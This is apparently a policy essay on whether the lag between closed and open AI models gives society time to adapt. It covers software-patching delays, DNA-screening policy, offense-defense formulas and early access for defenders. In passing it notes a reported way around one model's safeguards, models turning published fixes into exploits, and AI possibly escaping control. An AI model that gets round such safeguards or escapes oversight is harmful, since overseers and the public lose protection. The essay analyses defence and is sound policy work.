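The second pillar, information security, protects model weights from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think companies can keep out the most capable states without crippling their own research, so they aim to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

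The third pillar, AI security, covers the safeguards on closed models. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that companies check the identity of customers who need access to dangerous subjects, and that developers be partly liable if someone uses their models to cause great harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues think all this is necessary because attackers have the advantage in the two areas that worry them most. A virus copies itself while scientists are looking for a treatment. Infrastructure operators often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years, because they can't switch the system off or because the company that made the software no longer exists. An attacker needs only one flaw, so the defender has to fix them all. They accept that widely available AI is fine where it favours defenders, and that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

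Slow repairs are a serious problem for Toner's plan, since a power company that needs ten years to replace its software can't do so during a lag of six months. They are also a problem for nonproliferation, because governments would have to keep attackers from getting the ability to harm the company for those ten years, even as that ability became cheaper every year. Neither approach works by itself here, so the company needs some quicker protection, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet.

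Nonproliferation also depends on cooperation between rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to guard its chips out of self-interest, as the Soviet Union and the United States did with nuclear material. But Chinese companies published the weights of the leading open models of 2026. The proposed limit on virology models may also have come too late, since open models were already close to human experts in 2025, at least on written tests.

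### Resilience with or without a lag

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation more firmly than Toner does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If society relies on keeping a model secret, one leak removes the protection. Requiring everyone to use the same few approved models also means that one flaw affects all users, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

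They would rather invest in resilience, by which they mean making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm that does occur. Most of their recommendations would be useful however AI develops, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and legal protection for researchers. They also want to promote open models, so that defenders everywhere can use them. They concede that this could backfire if AI became powerful enough to escape control, and say governments should be ready to change course.

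This differs from Toner, who values the delay before open models catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is very hard to identify AI's risks before people start using it, whereas Toner's plan works best with a clear forecast.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan consider what governments should do now that AI poses more obvious cyber risks. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that the danger could justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies rather than the criminals responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They don't rule out such measures, but want stronger reasons for them.

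By this standard, a voluntary scheme for testing models before release is fairly mild, and they think it could give defenders more time. A permanent licensing system for models would be much more extreme. They worry that governments would gradually adopt one, since enforcing nonproliferation requires tighter rules whenever models get cheaper. If restrictions can gain only a few months, they say, the urgent task is to use those months to protect schools, hospitals and power grids.

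Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that security researchers have had automatic tools for finding software flaws for years. These tools search faster than any human, anyone can download them, and they have become an important part of defence. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because most of the older tools left an attacker to work out how to exploit a flaw, whereas GLM-5.3 can write the whole exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes were painful, with teenagers able to take down major websites.

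Other critics say that even a short restriction has drawbacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a restriction may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and take money and attention away from repairing weak systems. *Cybersecurity*, from the foreign policy institute CEPA, argues that restrictions may only delay skilled attackers while leaving defenders without good tools. It notes that the hosting company Hugging Face ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines during a security investigation. A restricted release does less damage if it includes hospitals and small software makers than if it is limited to a few large firms.

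*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a narrow window for preparing while threats from open models are still fairly limited. It argues that this preparation should reinforce controls on AI, not replace them.

### Objections and replies

Several threats might arrive together. Toner herself says she would not like society's chances if new forms of misuse coincided with economic disruption, international conflict and the possible loss of control over AI. Even if each threat came with a reasonable amount of time to prepare, defenders could still run out of time because they would need the same people for all of them. For example, a water company with one security team could deal with only two of three threats in six months if each needed three months of work.

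General-purpose defences reduce this problem. A tested plan for running a hospital without computers helps after any cyber attack, and disease monitoring detects natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. But these measures mostly limit damage, and fixing each weakness still takes specialised work.

Another objection is that nobody is in charge of adaptation. An AI company can decide alone to delay a model, but adaptation needs money from legislatures and work by thousands of separate organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is one reason governments have done so little, and they especially doubt that the American federal government can coordinate the work. Bernardi and colleagues add that countries may need to act together, which is even slower.

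Toner finds some hope in the same fact, because a state government or a small company can start without waiting for an international treaty. This holds for a hospital improving its own backups, but less so for shared protections such as DNA screening, since a criminal can go to whichever supplier doesn't check. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well prepared a society is, which could at least expose the gaps, though governments would still have to decide who should close them.

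People may also ignore a warning until something terrible happens. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. With AI, the evidence that could persuade doubters comes slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI's abilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of their effects on society.

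One reply is to agree in advance that a demonstrated ability is enough reason to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that a model able to help design dangerous diseases is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. It recommends planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building tests too early.

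The same reasoning can apply to defences. If an attack has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a defence would prevent a fraction *r* of that loss, the defence is worth its cost *C* when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

For example, a defence that costs $100 million and would halve a $10 billion loss is worth building if the chance of the attack is above 2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because nobody has a sound basis for estimating *p* for catastrophic AI risks. They prefer measures that help even if the forecast is wrong. Such measures are much easier to justify to people who doubt the AI threat than a costly defence against that threat alone. A government can justify a vaccine factory, for instance, by the risk of a natural pandemic.

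### Who has taken up the idea

AISI, a British government body, has made the clearest official use of this idea. In July 2026, it described the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for cyber defenders who have access to the best closed systems. AISI measures how long that time is, but hospitals and companies have to do the preparing themselves.

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan found little US federal action on resilience. They mention a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks, but at that point it was only a set of recommendations.

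AI companies have also adopted the idea. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from autumn 2026, says the world is in a brief "defender's window". It asks governments to give defenders advanced AI before offensive abilities spread, and to require AI developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. These duties would partly answer the objection that nobody is in charge. OpenAI would benefit from the plan because it sells the kind of AI it wants governments to provide.

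## How long do defences take to put in place?

Organisations that fully repair a serious software flaw typically take about six weeks, well within a lag of four to seven months. The United States has needed more than twenty years to make companies check who is ordering synthetic DNA, and its rules still don't cover everyone. Most other defences fall between these two, and those that need a new law, a factory or new equipment have generally taken longer than the lag.

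### Installing software fixes

Repairing software takes four steps. Somebody finds the flaw, a programmer writes a fix, the software's maker ships it as an update, and users install it. The best public figures are for how long installation takes.

Every year the telecoms company Verizon reports on how organisations deal with flaws that attackers have already exploited, as listed by CISA, the American cyber security agency. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully fix such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in the latest report. The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median presumably covers only the flaws they did fix, so it understates the typical delay.

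The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median repair took only 9 days by this measure. But 35 per cent of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, and 9 per cent, about 47 million, had no prospect of being repaired soon.

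The two sets of figures are compatible, because a flaw is only partly fixed if even one machine is missed. Suppose each affected machine has a 91 per cent chance of getting the fix, independently of the others. An organisation with 14 affected machines would then fix all of them only 27 per cent of the time (0.91^14 ≈ 0.27).

The main problem seems to be the number of flaws. Over four years, the cases in Qualys's records grew from 69 million to 527 million. The share still open after four weeks fell from about 45 per cent to 35, but the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million. Some of this growth may be because Qualys was scanning more machines. Qualys also promotes automatic repair, so it has a commercial reason to stress the limits of human work. Still, attackers are exploiting the backlog. Software flaws accounted for 31 per cent of the incidents Verizon analysed and stolen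 passwords for 13 per cent, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). These data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws.

The lag being longer than 43 days does not mean that fixes are installed fast enough, because new flaws keep appearing and the delay recurs with every fix. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a model such as GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn the fix into a working exploit, as Lee found. Once attackers have such a model, an organisation may be exposed for most of the time between a fix's release and its installation, however long the lag was.

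The lag is therefore most useful for permanently speeding up the installation of fixes, for example by turning on automatic updates, and for fixing old flaws. Some organisations also fix flaws that are likely to be exploited before CISA lists them. They did this in 64 million cases in 2025, 30 per cent more than the year before, but the total number of cases grew faster, so the share fixed before listing fell from 17 to 12 per cent.

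Old equipment is much harder to protect. Hospital scanners and factory controllers often stay in use for ten years or more, and the manufacturer may stop issuing updates before the owner can afford a replacement. On 13 November 2026, instability in decades-old American air-traffic equipment stopped flights across the country. The White House then asked Congress for money to finish modernising the system, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Replacing equipment like this would take longer than seven months.

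### Twenty years of DNA screening

Laboratories can order DNA by typing in the sequence they want. Suppliers can screen these orders by checking whether the sequence comes from something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American debate back to 2002, when scientists reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without using any live virus. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every order. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London.

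In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended common screening standards and said that federal research money should depend on using suppliers that met them. The government published voluntary guidance in October 2010. It did not attach conditions to funding until the 2024 framework, which it planned to apply from April 2025.

That framework never fully took effect. President Trump withdrew the order behind it in January 2025, and in May told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than 400 days later, a letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a new version existed. The White House finally published one on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it will come fully into force in October 2027, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

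Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding.

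The policy still leaves large gaps. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding, which leaves about a quarter outside the rules. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes several biosecurity experts on other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules don't apply to machines already in use, and that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen.

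Two bills in Congress would extend screening to privately funded customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, wants Congress to pass a combined version early in its next term and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. On that schedule, binding rules for the whole American market would arrive in about 2028.

Britain and the European Union started later. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) gives most of the dates below.

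| | Voluntary guidance | Binding rules | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2010 | November 2026, for federally funded buyers | In full force from October 2027; wider bills before Congress |
| United Kingdom | October 2024 | None | Government to decide by July 2027 whether to make the guidance law |
| European Union | National rules differ or don't exist | Proposed in December 2025 | Adoption expected in 2027 |

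The European proposal covers every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU and includes fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. In Britain, ministers are considering new legislation on biological weapons, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

Twenty years is a poor estimate of how long it would take to introduce screening in an emergency, because for much of that time few people thought it was urgent. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. But even if the White House had met its 90-day deadline and then allowed the same 340 days for the rules to take effect, the recent process would have taken 14 months, twice the upper end of the lag.

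Supporters of screening are planning for years of work. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which of the remaining suppliers might let an order through.

### Laws and industry standards

An industry can sometimes agree on a standard faster than a government can pass a law. A group of German DNA companies began discussing a code of conduct for screening in April 2008 and finished it 19 months later, in November 2009. Meanwhile, two larger manufacturers proposed a cheaper method that needed no human experts. They withdrew it within about two months, after critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did. The finished code was binding only on companies that chose to adopt it, and several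 at the final meeting had not decided whether to do so.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, took longer. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. The first duties, which cover reporting security problems, began four years later, in September 2026, a date confirmed in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The law's main requirements start later still.

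Governments can relax a rule more quickly. In November 2026, a White House task force urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of flexibility if they voluntarily report security flaws and incidents in good faith. This could encourage companies to share warnings sooner, though they would still have to fix their systems.

### Vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring

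Some defences against a disease can start only once the disease has appeared. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) sets a target of being able to develop vaccines and treatments within 100 days. Even if Britain meets it, people would need other protection for the first three months. A lag in AI gives a government time to build the laboratories and factories that would make the target realistic, though it can't directly shorten the 100 days.

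Protective equipment can fill part of the gap if a country has already stored it. Britain's pandemic plan, published in March 2026, runs to 2030 and has about £1 billion in funding. It includes refilling national stockpiles, signing supply contracts and working out how to distribute the equipment. Hospitals could receive stockpiled masks long before a new vaccine was ready, but a government that starts buying during a pandemic has to compete with other countries for supplies.

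Disease monitoring shows that a fast tool can be slow to introduce. British hospitals are using metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, to identify severe lung infections. It takes seven hours on average, while standard tests take two to three days. In 2025 the government promised to expand the service from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30. A year later, the network had 18 sites. Britain has also set up a wastewater system that can test for 12 priority pathogens at 31 sites.

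The table below compares these times with the four-to-seven-month lag. Response times are counted from when the threat appears, and the others from the decision or proposal.

| Defence | Time | Within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| **Days** | | |
| Identify an unknown lung infection | 7 hours | Yes, at hospitals with the service |
| Install a fix on one machine | 9 days (median) | Yes, but 9 per cent stay open |
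| **Months** | | |
| Fix a flaw throughout an organisation | 43 days (median) | Yes, but most flaws are never fully fixed |
| Develop a new vaccine | 100 days (aim); 11 months for Covid-19 | Only if the aim proves realistic |
| Phase in the US DNA policy after publication | 11 months | No |
| **Years** | | |
| Expand metagenomics from 10 trusts to 18 sites | About 1 year | No |
| Agree an industry code on DNA screening | 19 months | No |
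| US DNA policy, from the 2025 order to full force | 29 months | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from proposal to first duties | 4 years | No |
| Replace old air-traffic equipment | Decades | No |

### Preparing without knowing the threat

Defenders can start the slow work before they know exactly which ability will spread or what an attacker will do with it. Metagenomics lets doctors identify a microbe without first guessing which one to look for. Factories for mRNA vaccines, like the one Moderna has opened in Britain, can switch from one vaccine to another more easily than older plants. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance or compensation for fraud victims, which would work whatever trick the criminal used.

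Governments can also practise. For Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, the organisers invented a new virus from a fictional island and kept most of the details secret from the thousands of people taking part. They wanted lessons that would apply to many diseases. The government used the exercise to test its Biothreats Radar, which combines information on outbreaks for 14 departments and agencies, and then used the Radar in a real hantavirus outbreak in 2026. However, it did not plan to publish the lessons from Pegasus until winter 2026, so other organisations may have to wait a long time for them.

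DNA screening depends more on knowing the threat. Suppliers have traditionally compared orders with lists of known dangerous sequences, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools may design dangerous sequences that the lists miss. A government can set up customer checks and reporting in advance, but it has to keep testing and updating the screening software.

### Does AI speed up the slow steps?

AI clearly helps with finding software flaws, as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders, showed in 2026. The effect on the total repair time is smaller. For a single flaw,

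total time = finding + writing + shipping + installing

Suppose these take 60, 10, 7 and 43 days, for a total of 120. Only the last figure is measured. If AI cuts finding to one day, the total falls to 61 days. If it also writes the fix in a day, the total falls to 52 days, most of which is installation.

Finding more flaws can even slow the installation of fixes. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced about 50 per cent more critical flaws than a year earlier. A team that can install 100 fixes a month but receives 150 will be 300 behind after six months, which is three months' work. The people who write fixes can also fall behind. The centre says a flood of reports forced some flaw-reporting programmes to close, including one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

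AI could also speed up the installation of fixes. Abbasi argues for systems that confirm a flaw matters on a particular network and then repair it automatically. Verizon's analysts suggest that current methods may be near their limit as long as people have to sort the flaws, approve each change and wait for a suitable time to make it. Those checks are useful because a faulty update can stop a hospital's equipment as effectively as an attack. Organisations can probably automate updates to office laptops much sooner than to ventilators.

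British health officials already use AI to predict which strains of bird flu might infect people, and a Cambridge team has used it to design a vaccine meant to protect against a whole family of viruses. In October 2026, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). But a new vaccine still has to go through human trials and be manufactured.

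AI has less effect on delays that come from politics or budgets. NIST, the American standards institute, has to write the new DNA screening standards and test the software against them, but the White House gave it no guaranteed money for the work. Better models could help NIST design those tests, but Congress would still have to fund them.

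## Is the lag a single window or a lasting advantage for defenders?

The lag can be either, depending on the defence. Some defences keep working once they are in place, so a single lag is enough to prepare them. Others work only while defenders have better AI than attackers, so defenders have to secure that advantage again with every new model.

On the single-window view, society gets one period to prepare for each dangerous ability. If a browser maker fixes every flaw that a new model can find before criminals get a similar model, those fixes keep protecting users even if the lag later disappears.

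On the view that the lag is a lasting advantage, attackers' models keep improving, but defenders stay safe by always using newer ones. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, compares this contest to the endless one between pathogens and vaccines, and calls for AI systems that monitor power grids and DNA orders around the clock. Such a lead can last because, as Pilz and colleagues argue, the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first.

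### A formula for the defenders' edge

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows who would benefit from a standing advantage. Suppose the ability of frontier models grows at a steady rate *g*, attackers use models *L* months behind the frontier, and defenders need *d* months to put a new model to work. Then

defenders' edge = *g* × (*L* − *d*)

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month. With a lag of five months, the edge is:

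| Months defenders need (*d*) | Age of defenders' model compared with attackers' | Edge in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months newer | +4.7 |
| 2 | 3 months newer | +3.5 |
| 5 | The same | 0 |
| 8 | 3 months older | −3.5 |

Open models trail the frontier by five months, so a hospital that takes eight months to approve and install a new security tool is three months behind criminals who use those models. If progress were twice as fast, every figure in the last column would double, so quick defenders would be safer and slow ones would be in more danger.

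The US Department of War (2026) aims for the top row. In January it set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. This is only a target, and few hospitals have as much influence over their suppliers.

Defenders also have to keep updating their models. A security team that takes two months to install a model but replaces it only every six months starts with a 3.5-point edge and is 3.5 points behind just before the next replacement.

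The formula leaves out several things. Attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards have almost no lag, so any defender who needs time to install that model is behind them. Attackers can also start quickly because they don't have to get a new tool through a large organisation's approval process, as Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out. But the essay also notes that defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. A company that can read its own source code may find a flaw before an outsider with a slightly better model does.

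### What happens when both sides improve

A newer model protects people only if its extra ability helps defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, which is much like asking what happens when both get better AI.

One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find and fix *D*. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, so the number they can expect to have is

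*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers benefit at first because the two sides tend to find different ones, but defenders benefit later, once they have found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along a border but a large one can cover all of it. They add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders.

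In this example, a lead helps defenders, but failing to search hurts them more than the lead helps. If attackers find five flaws and defenders find eight, attackers can expect one usable flaw instead of the 2.5 they could expect if defenders had no lead. If defenders don't search at all, attackers can use all five. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues more generally that heavy investment favours defenders, but only if organisations actually make it. Many hospitals and small companies may never reach the stage at which better tools favour them.

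Spending more doesn't always give defenders the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably favours the attacker at every scale, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, 10 interceptors facing 10 missiles let two through on average, and 100 facing 100 let 20 through. They left pathogen attacks for later work, so their results don't settle which side more investment would favour in biology.

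There may be no single answer even for cyber security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean the cost of attacks, the damage they do or the temptation to attack, and these can change in different directions. The paper suggests that an overall verdict would be of little use, since the aim is to shift the balance towards defence either way.

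### Old flaws and new code

The zero-day formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If that is true, defenders can eventually finish the search, and the single-window view is right. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* takes this position on the Firefox browser, saying that "the defects are finite". An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had just helped Mozilla's programmers find 271 flaws, which they fixed in a single release.

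Firefox also shows that one search may not be enough. An earlier search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already led to fixes for 22 security flaws two releases before. Some of the difference may come from a wider search, but a better model can evidently reopen the window by finding flaws that an earlier one missed. Mozilla expects this to stop eventually. It has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it thinks people can understand Firefox well enough to limit how obscure its flaws can be. It warns that this could change if AI writes code that humans no longer understand.

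The security expert Schneier (2026) agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

Most software keeps changing, however, and new code brings new flaws. Google (2024) describes research showing that most flaws are in new or recently changed code and that their number falls exponentially as code ages. If a flaw survives for *m* years on average, the share still there after *t* years is

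share remaining = *e*^(−*t*/*m*)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has about one seventh as many as new code. These figures are based only on flaws that people and older tools could find, so a better model may still find many in old code, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox.

If programmers keep adding flaws at a steady rate, the total number of flaws settles at the number added each year multiplied by a flaw's average lifetime in years. A company that adds 100 a year and takes an average of 2.5 years to remove each one has about 250 at any time. If AI cut the average lifetime to six months, it would still have about 50. The company has to keep finding and removing flaws, and it benefits from checking each new version with a better model than attackers have.

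Software developers could also make fewer mistakes to begin with. Google's Android team began writing new code in languages that prevent memory errors, which are common and dangerous flaws that let a program read or change the wrong part of memory. These errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, although most of the old code was still there. This protection doesn't depend on having a better model than the attacker. But the drop took five years, and Mozilla notes that such languages prevent only certain kinds of flaw.

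### Defences that wear out

Repairing a software flaw is a lasting fix, but a filter trained on last year's phishing emails may miss this year's. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) includes this kind of decay in a mathematical model of cyber security, which compares how much attackers and defenders each gain from a little more AI. Before defenders invest, attackers' AI only makes attacks stronger. Afterwards, it also makes the existing defences less effective, and this second gain grows with the amount defenders have to lose. Adding more of the same defence may therefore bring less protection than its early results suggest.

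Small differences in speed can matter a lot when attackers try many times. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the risk of a breach is very sensitive to how fast defenders detect an attack compared with how fast attackers get past each defence. In a simplified example, a network has ten layers of defence and an intruder has a 50 per cent chance of passing each one unnoticed, so about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If better AI raises the chance of passing each layer to 60 per cent, about one attack in 165 succeeds.

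Four more layers would bring the risk back down, so the network's owner doesn't necessarily need a newer model. Defenders can also slow an intruder by limiting the size of transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person's approval for risky actions.

### Why a better model may not help in biology

Having a better model may not be enough for defenders to counter an attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxin designed with a weak model, for which defenders might not easily find a treatment even with an excellent model for predicting proteins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

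Even if a model designed a good vaccine in a day, people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Stored masks and spare vaccine factories fit the single-window view much better, because a mask, for example, works equally well whichever model helped design the virus.

Screening DNA orders is closer to a continuing contest, because defenders must update the software as attackers' tools improve. Nouri proposes putting a defensive model inside the machines that make DNA, to stop production if it finds a toxin gene or an unusual combination. A government preparing for the same biological attack may therefore need to build some defences once and keep improving others.

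### The case for giving defenders earlier access

If defenders get a model *e* months before its public release, the formula becomes

defenders' edge = *g* × (*L* + *e* − *d*)

With a five-month lag, the hospital that needs eight months for installation would have to get each model three months early to be ready as soon as attackers are. Cutting its installation time to five months would have the same effect.

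*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the deliberate use of such head starts "differential access". It argues that developers look mainly at how criminals might misuse a model and too little at which defenders need it. Withholding a model from everyone can leave defenders worse equipped than attackers who use open models, steal a closed one or build their own.

The proposal has three levels. Developers would encourage everyone to use low-risk abilities, perhaps by publishing the model or paying for its adoption. For riskier abilities, they would check customers' identities and control what each customer could do. These controls are complicated to run and may keep small organisations out. Developers would give the most dangerous abilities only to a few vetted defenders.

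Even then, other organisations could benefit without having access to the model. In one of the proposed schemes, a government or developer keeps a powerful hacking model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences at their request. A water company, for example, could learn where its defences are weak without employing anyone who can run the model.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who also worked on the 2025 proposal, warn that defenders can easily waste a head start. They compare restricted release to a Covid lockdown, which gains time but cures nobody. China kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and its vaccines were weaker than Western ones, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

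They propose a government programme that would decide who needs help first, turn general models into tools those organisations can use, and send engineers to install them. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. One team is building a digital copy of a hospital so the tools can be tested safely. Work like this reduces *d* for the organisations where it is highest.

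So far, early access has gone mostly to organisations that were already quick. According to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, the launch partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing included 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved. Those firms' repairs protect many customers, but a power company also has its own old equipment, which no technology firm will repair for it.

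*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) supports investing in faster response. In its mathematical model, a defender invests first and an attacker then decides how hard to attack. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by spending nothing extra on finding flaws and making response 2.4 times as fast. Compared with a plan that can improve only the search for flaws, this cuts the expected time under attackers' control by 62 per cent and the defender's total costs by 38 per cent. These results depend on the values chosen for the example, but they suggest that an organisation that is slow to respond may do better to fix that before buying a better flaw-finding model.

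### Does a standing advantage justify permanent denial?

Toner has heard people argue that the frontier is what matters for misuse, because defenders can use the newest model against anything older. If so, governments would only need to keep attackers away from the newest models. She replies that this can work to some extent in some cases, but that it is only part of using the adaptation window and doesn't justify aiming for nonproliferation.

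The formula supports her argument. Defenders have an edge whenever the lag is longer than the time they need, so a defender who needs eight months benefits from a nine-month lag. In principle, an infinite lag would make that defender no safer against older models. Defenders can keep their edge even if attackers have every older model, as long as the defenders have something sufficiently better.

The argument for restricting access is stronger where newer models can't stop attacks made with older ones, as may be true of some biological attacks. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to limit the spread of such abilities, but doubt that anyone could fully control it for ever. Limits would still be useful while governments built defences that don't depend on AI, which is close to what Toner proposes.

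Her reply understates the difficulty that each new model may call for another delay where software keeps changing. Even if every restriction ended on time, society could still end up with a permanent system for deciding who gets new models first.

A lead can also lose its value if AI reaches a limit. Once both sides can find every flaw in a program, a newer model can't find any more. This would be good for a company that had fixed every flaw. In a field that favours attackers, defenders would have little advantage left except the ability to run more copies of their models, which Pilz and colleagues think could still help.

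### The costs of keeping a lead

Giving defenders a permanent lead requires somebody to decide who counts as a defender. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, accept that it divides organisations into those with access and those without, delays useful products and makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers say about their models. A small security firm without access would have to compete with rivals that always had better tools.

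Defensive AI can also be intrusive. Pilz and colleagues note that it might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might require monitoring their private messages. Nouri adds that attackers will try to tamper with defensive systems placed deep inside critical infrastructure.

Keeping *d* low has its own risks, because defensive software can itself do damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. The Department of War's memo, however, tells officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI, and sets up a board that can waive some of the usual requirements.

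Defenders would also depend on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. On 12 June 2026, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the Stimson Center, the rule was so hard to follow that Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models from everyone. The center warns that other countries may turn to Chinese AI to avoid the risk of losing access. The White House had also reportedly held up plans to give more firms access to Mythos, and Lawfare links this to a shortage of computing power.

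A security team that relied on Mythos to watch its network would have lost that protection the day it was withdrawn, but the flaws that Firefox's programmers had fixed with its help in April stayed fixed.

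## What did defenders gain from the 2026 head start in cyber security?

Firefox users got fixes for 271 security flaws about four months before anyone could download a model comparable to the one that had found them. For most other software, the gain is much harder to establish. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, but the most detailed count of fixes, from May 2026, covers only 530 flaws in open-source software, of which developers had fixed about one in seven.

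The 2026 head start is the closest thing so far to a test of using the lag to adapt. A company saw a dangerous ability first, warned the public and gave some defenders early access. Less than five months later, a model with similar abilities was free to download.

### Who got early access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. About 50 organisations could use it through Project Glasswing to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic chose companies whose software many others rely on, because one repair protects all their customers. Cisco, the internet company Cloudflare and at least one bank took part. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and companies worldwide build the code into their products.

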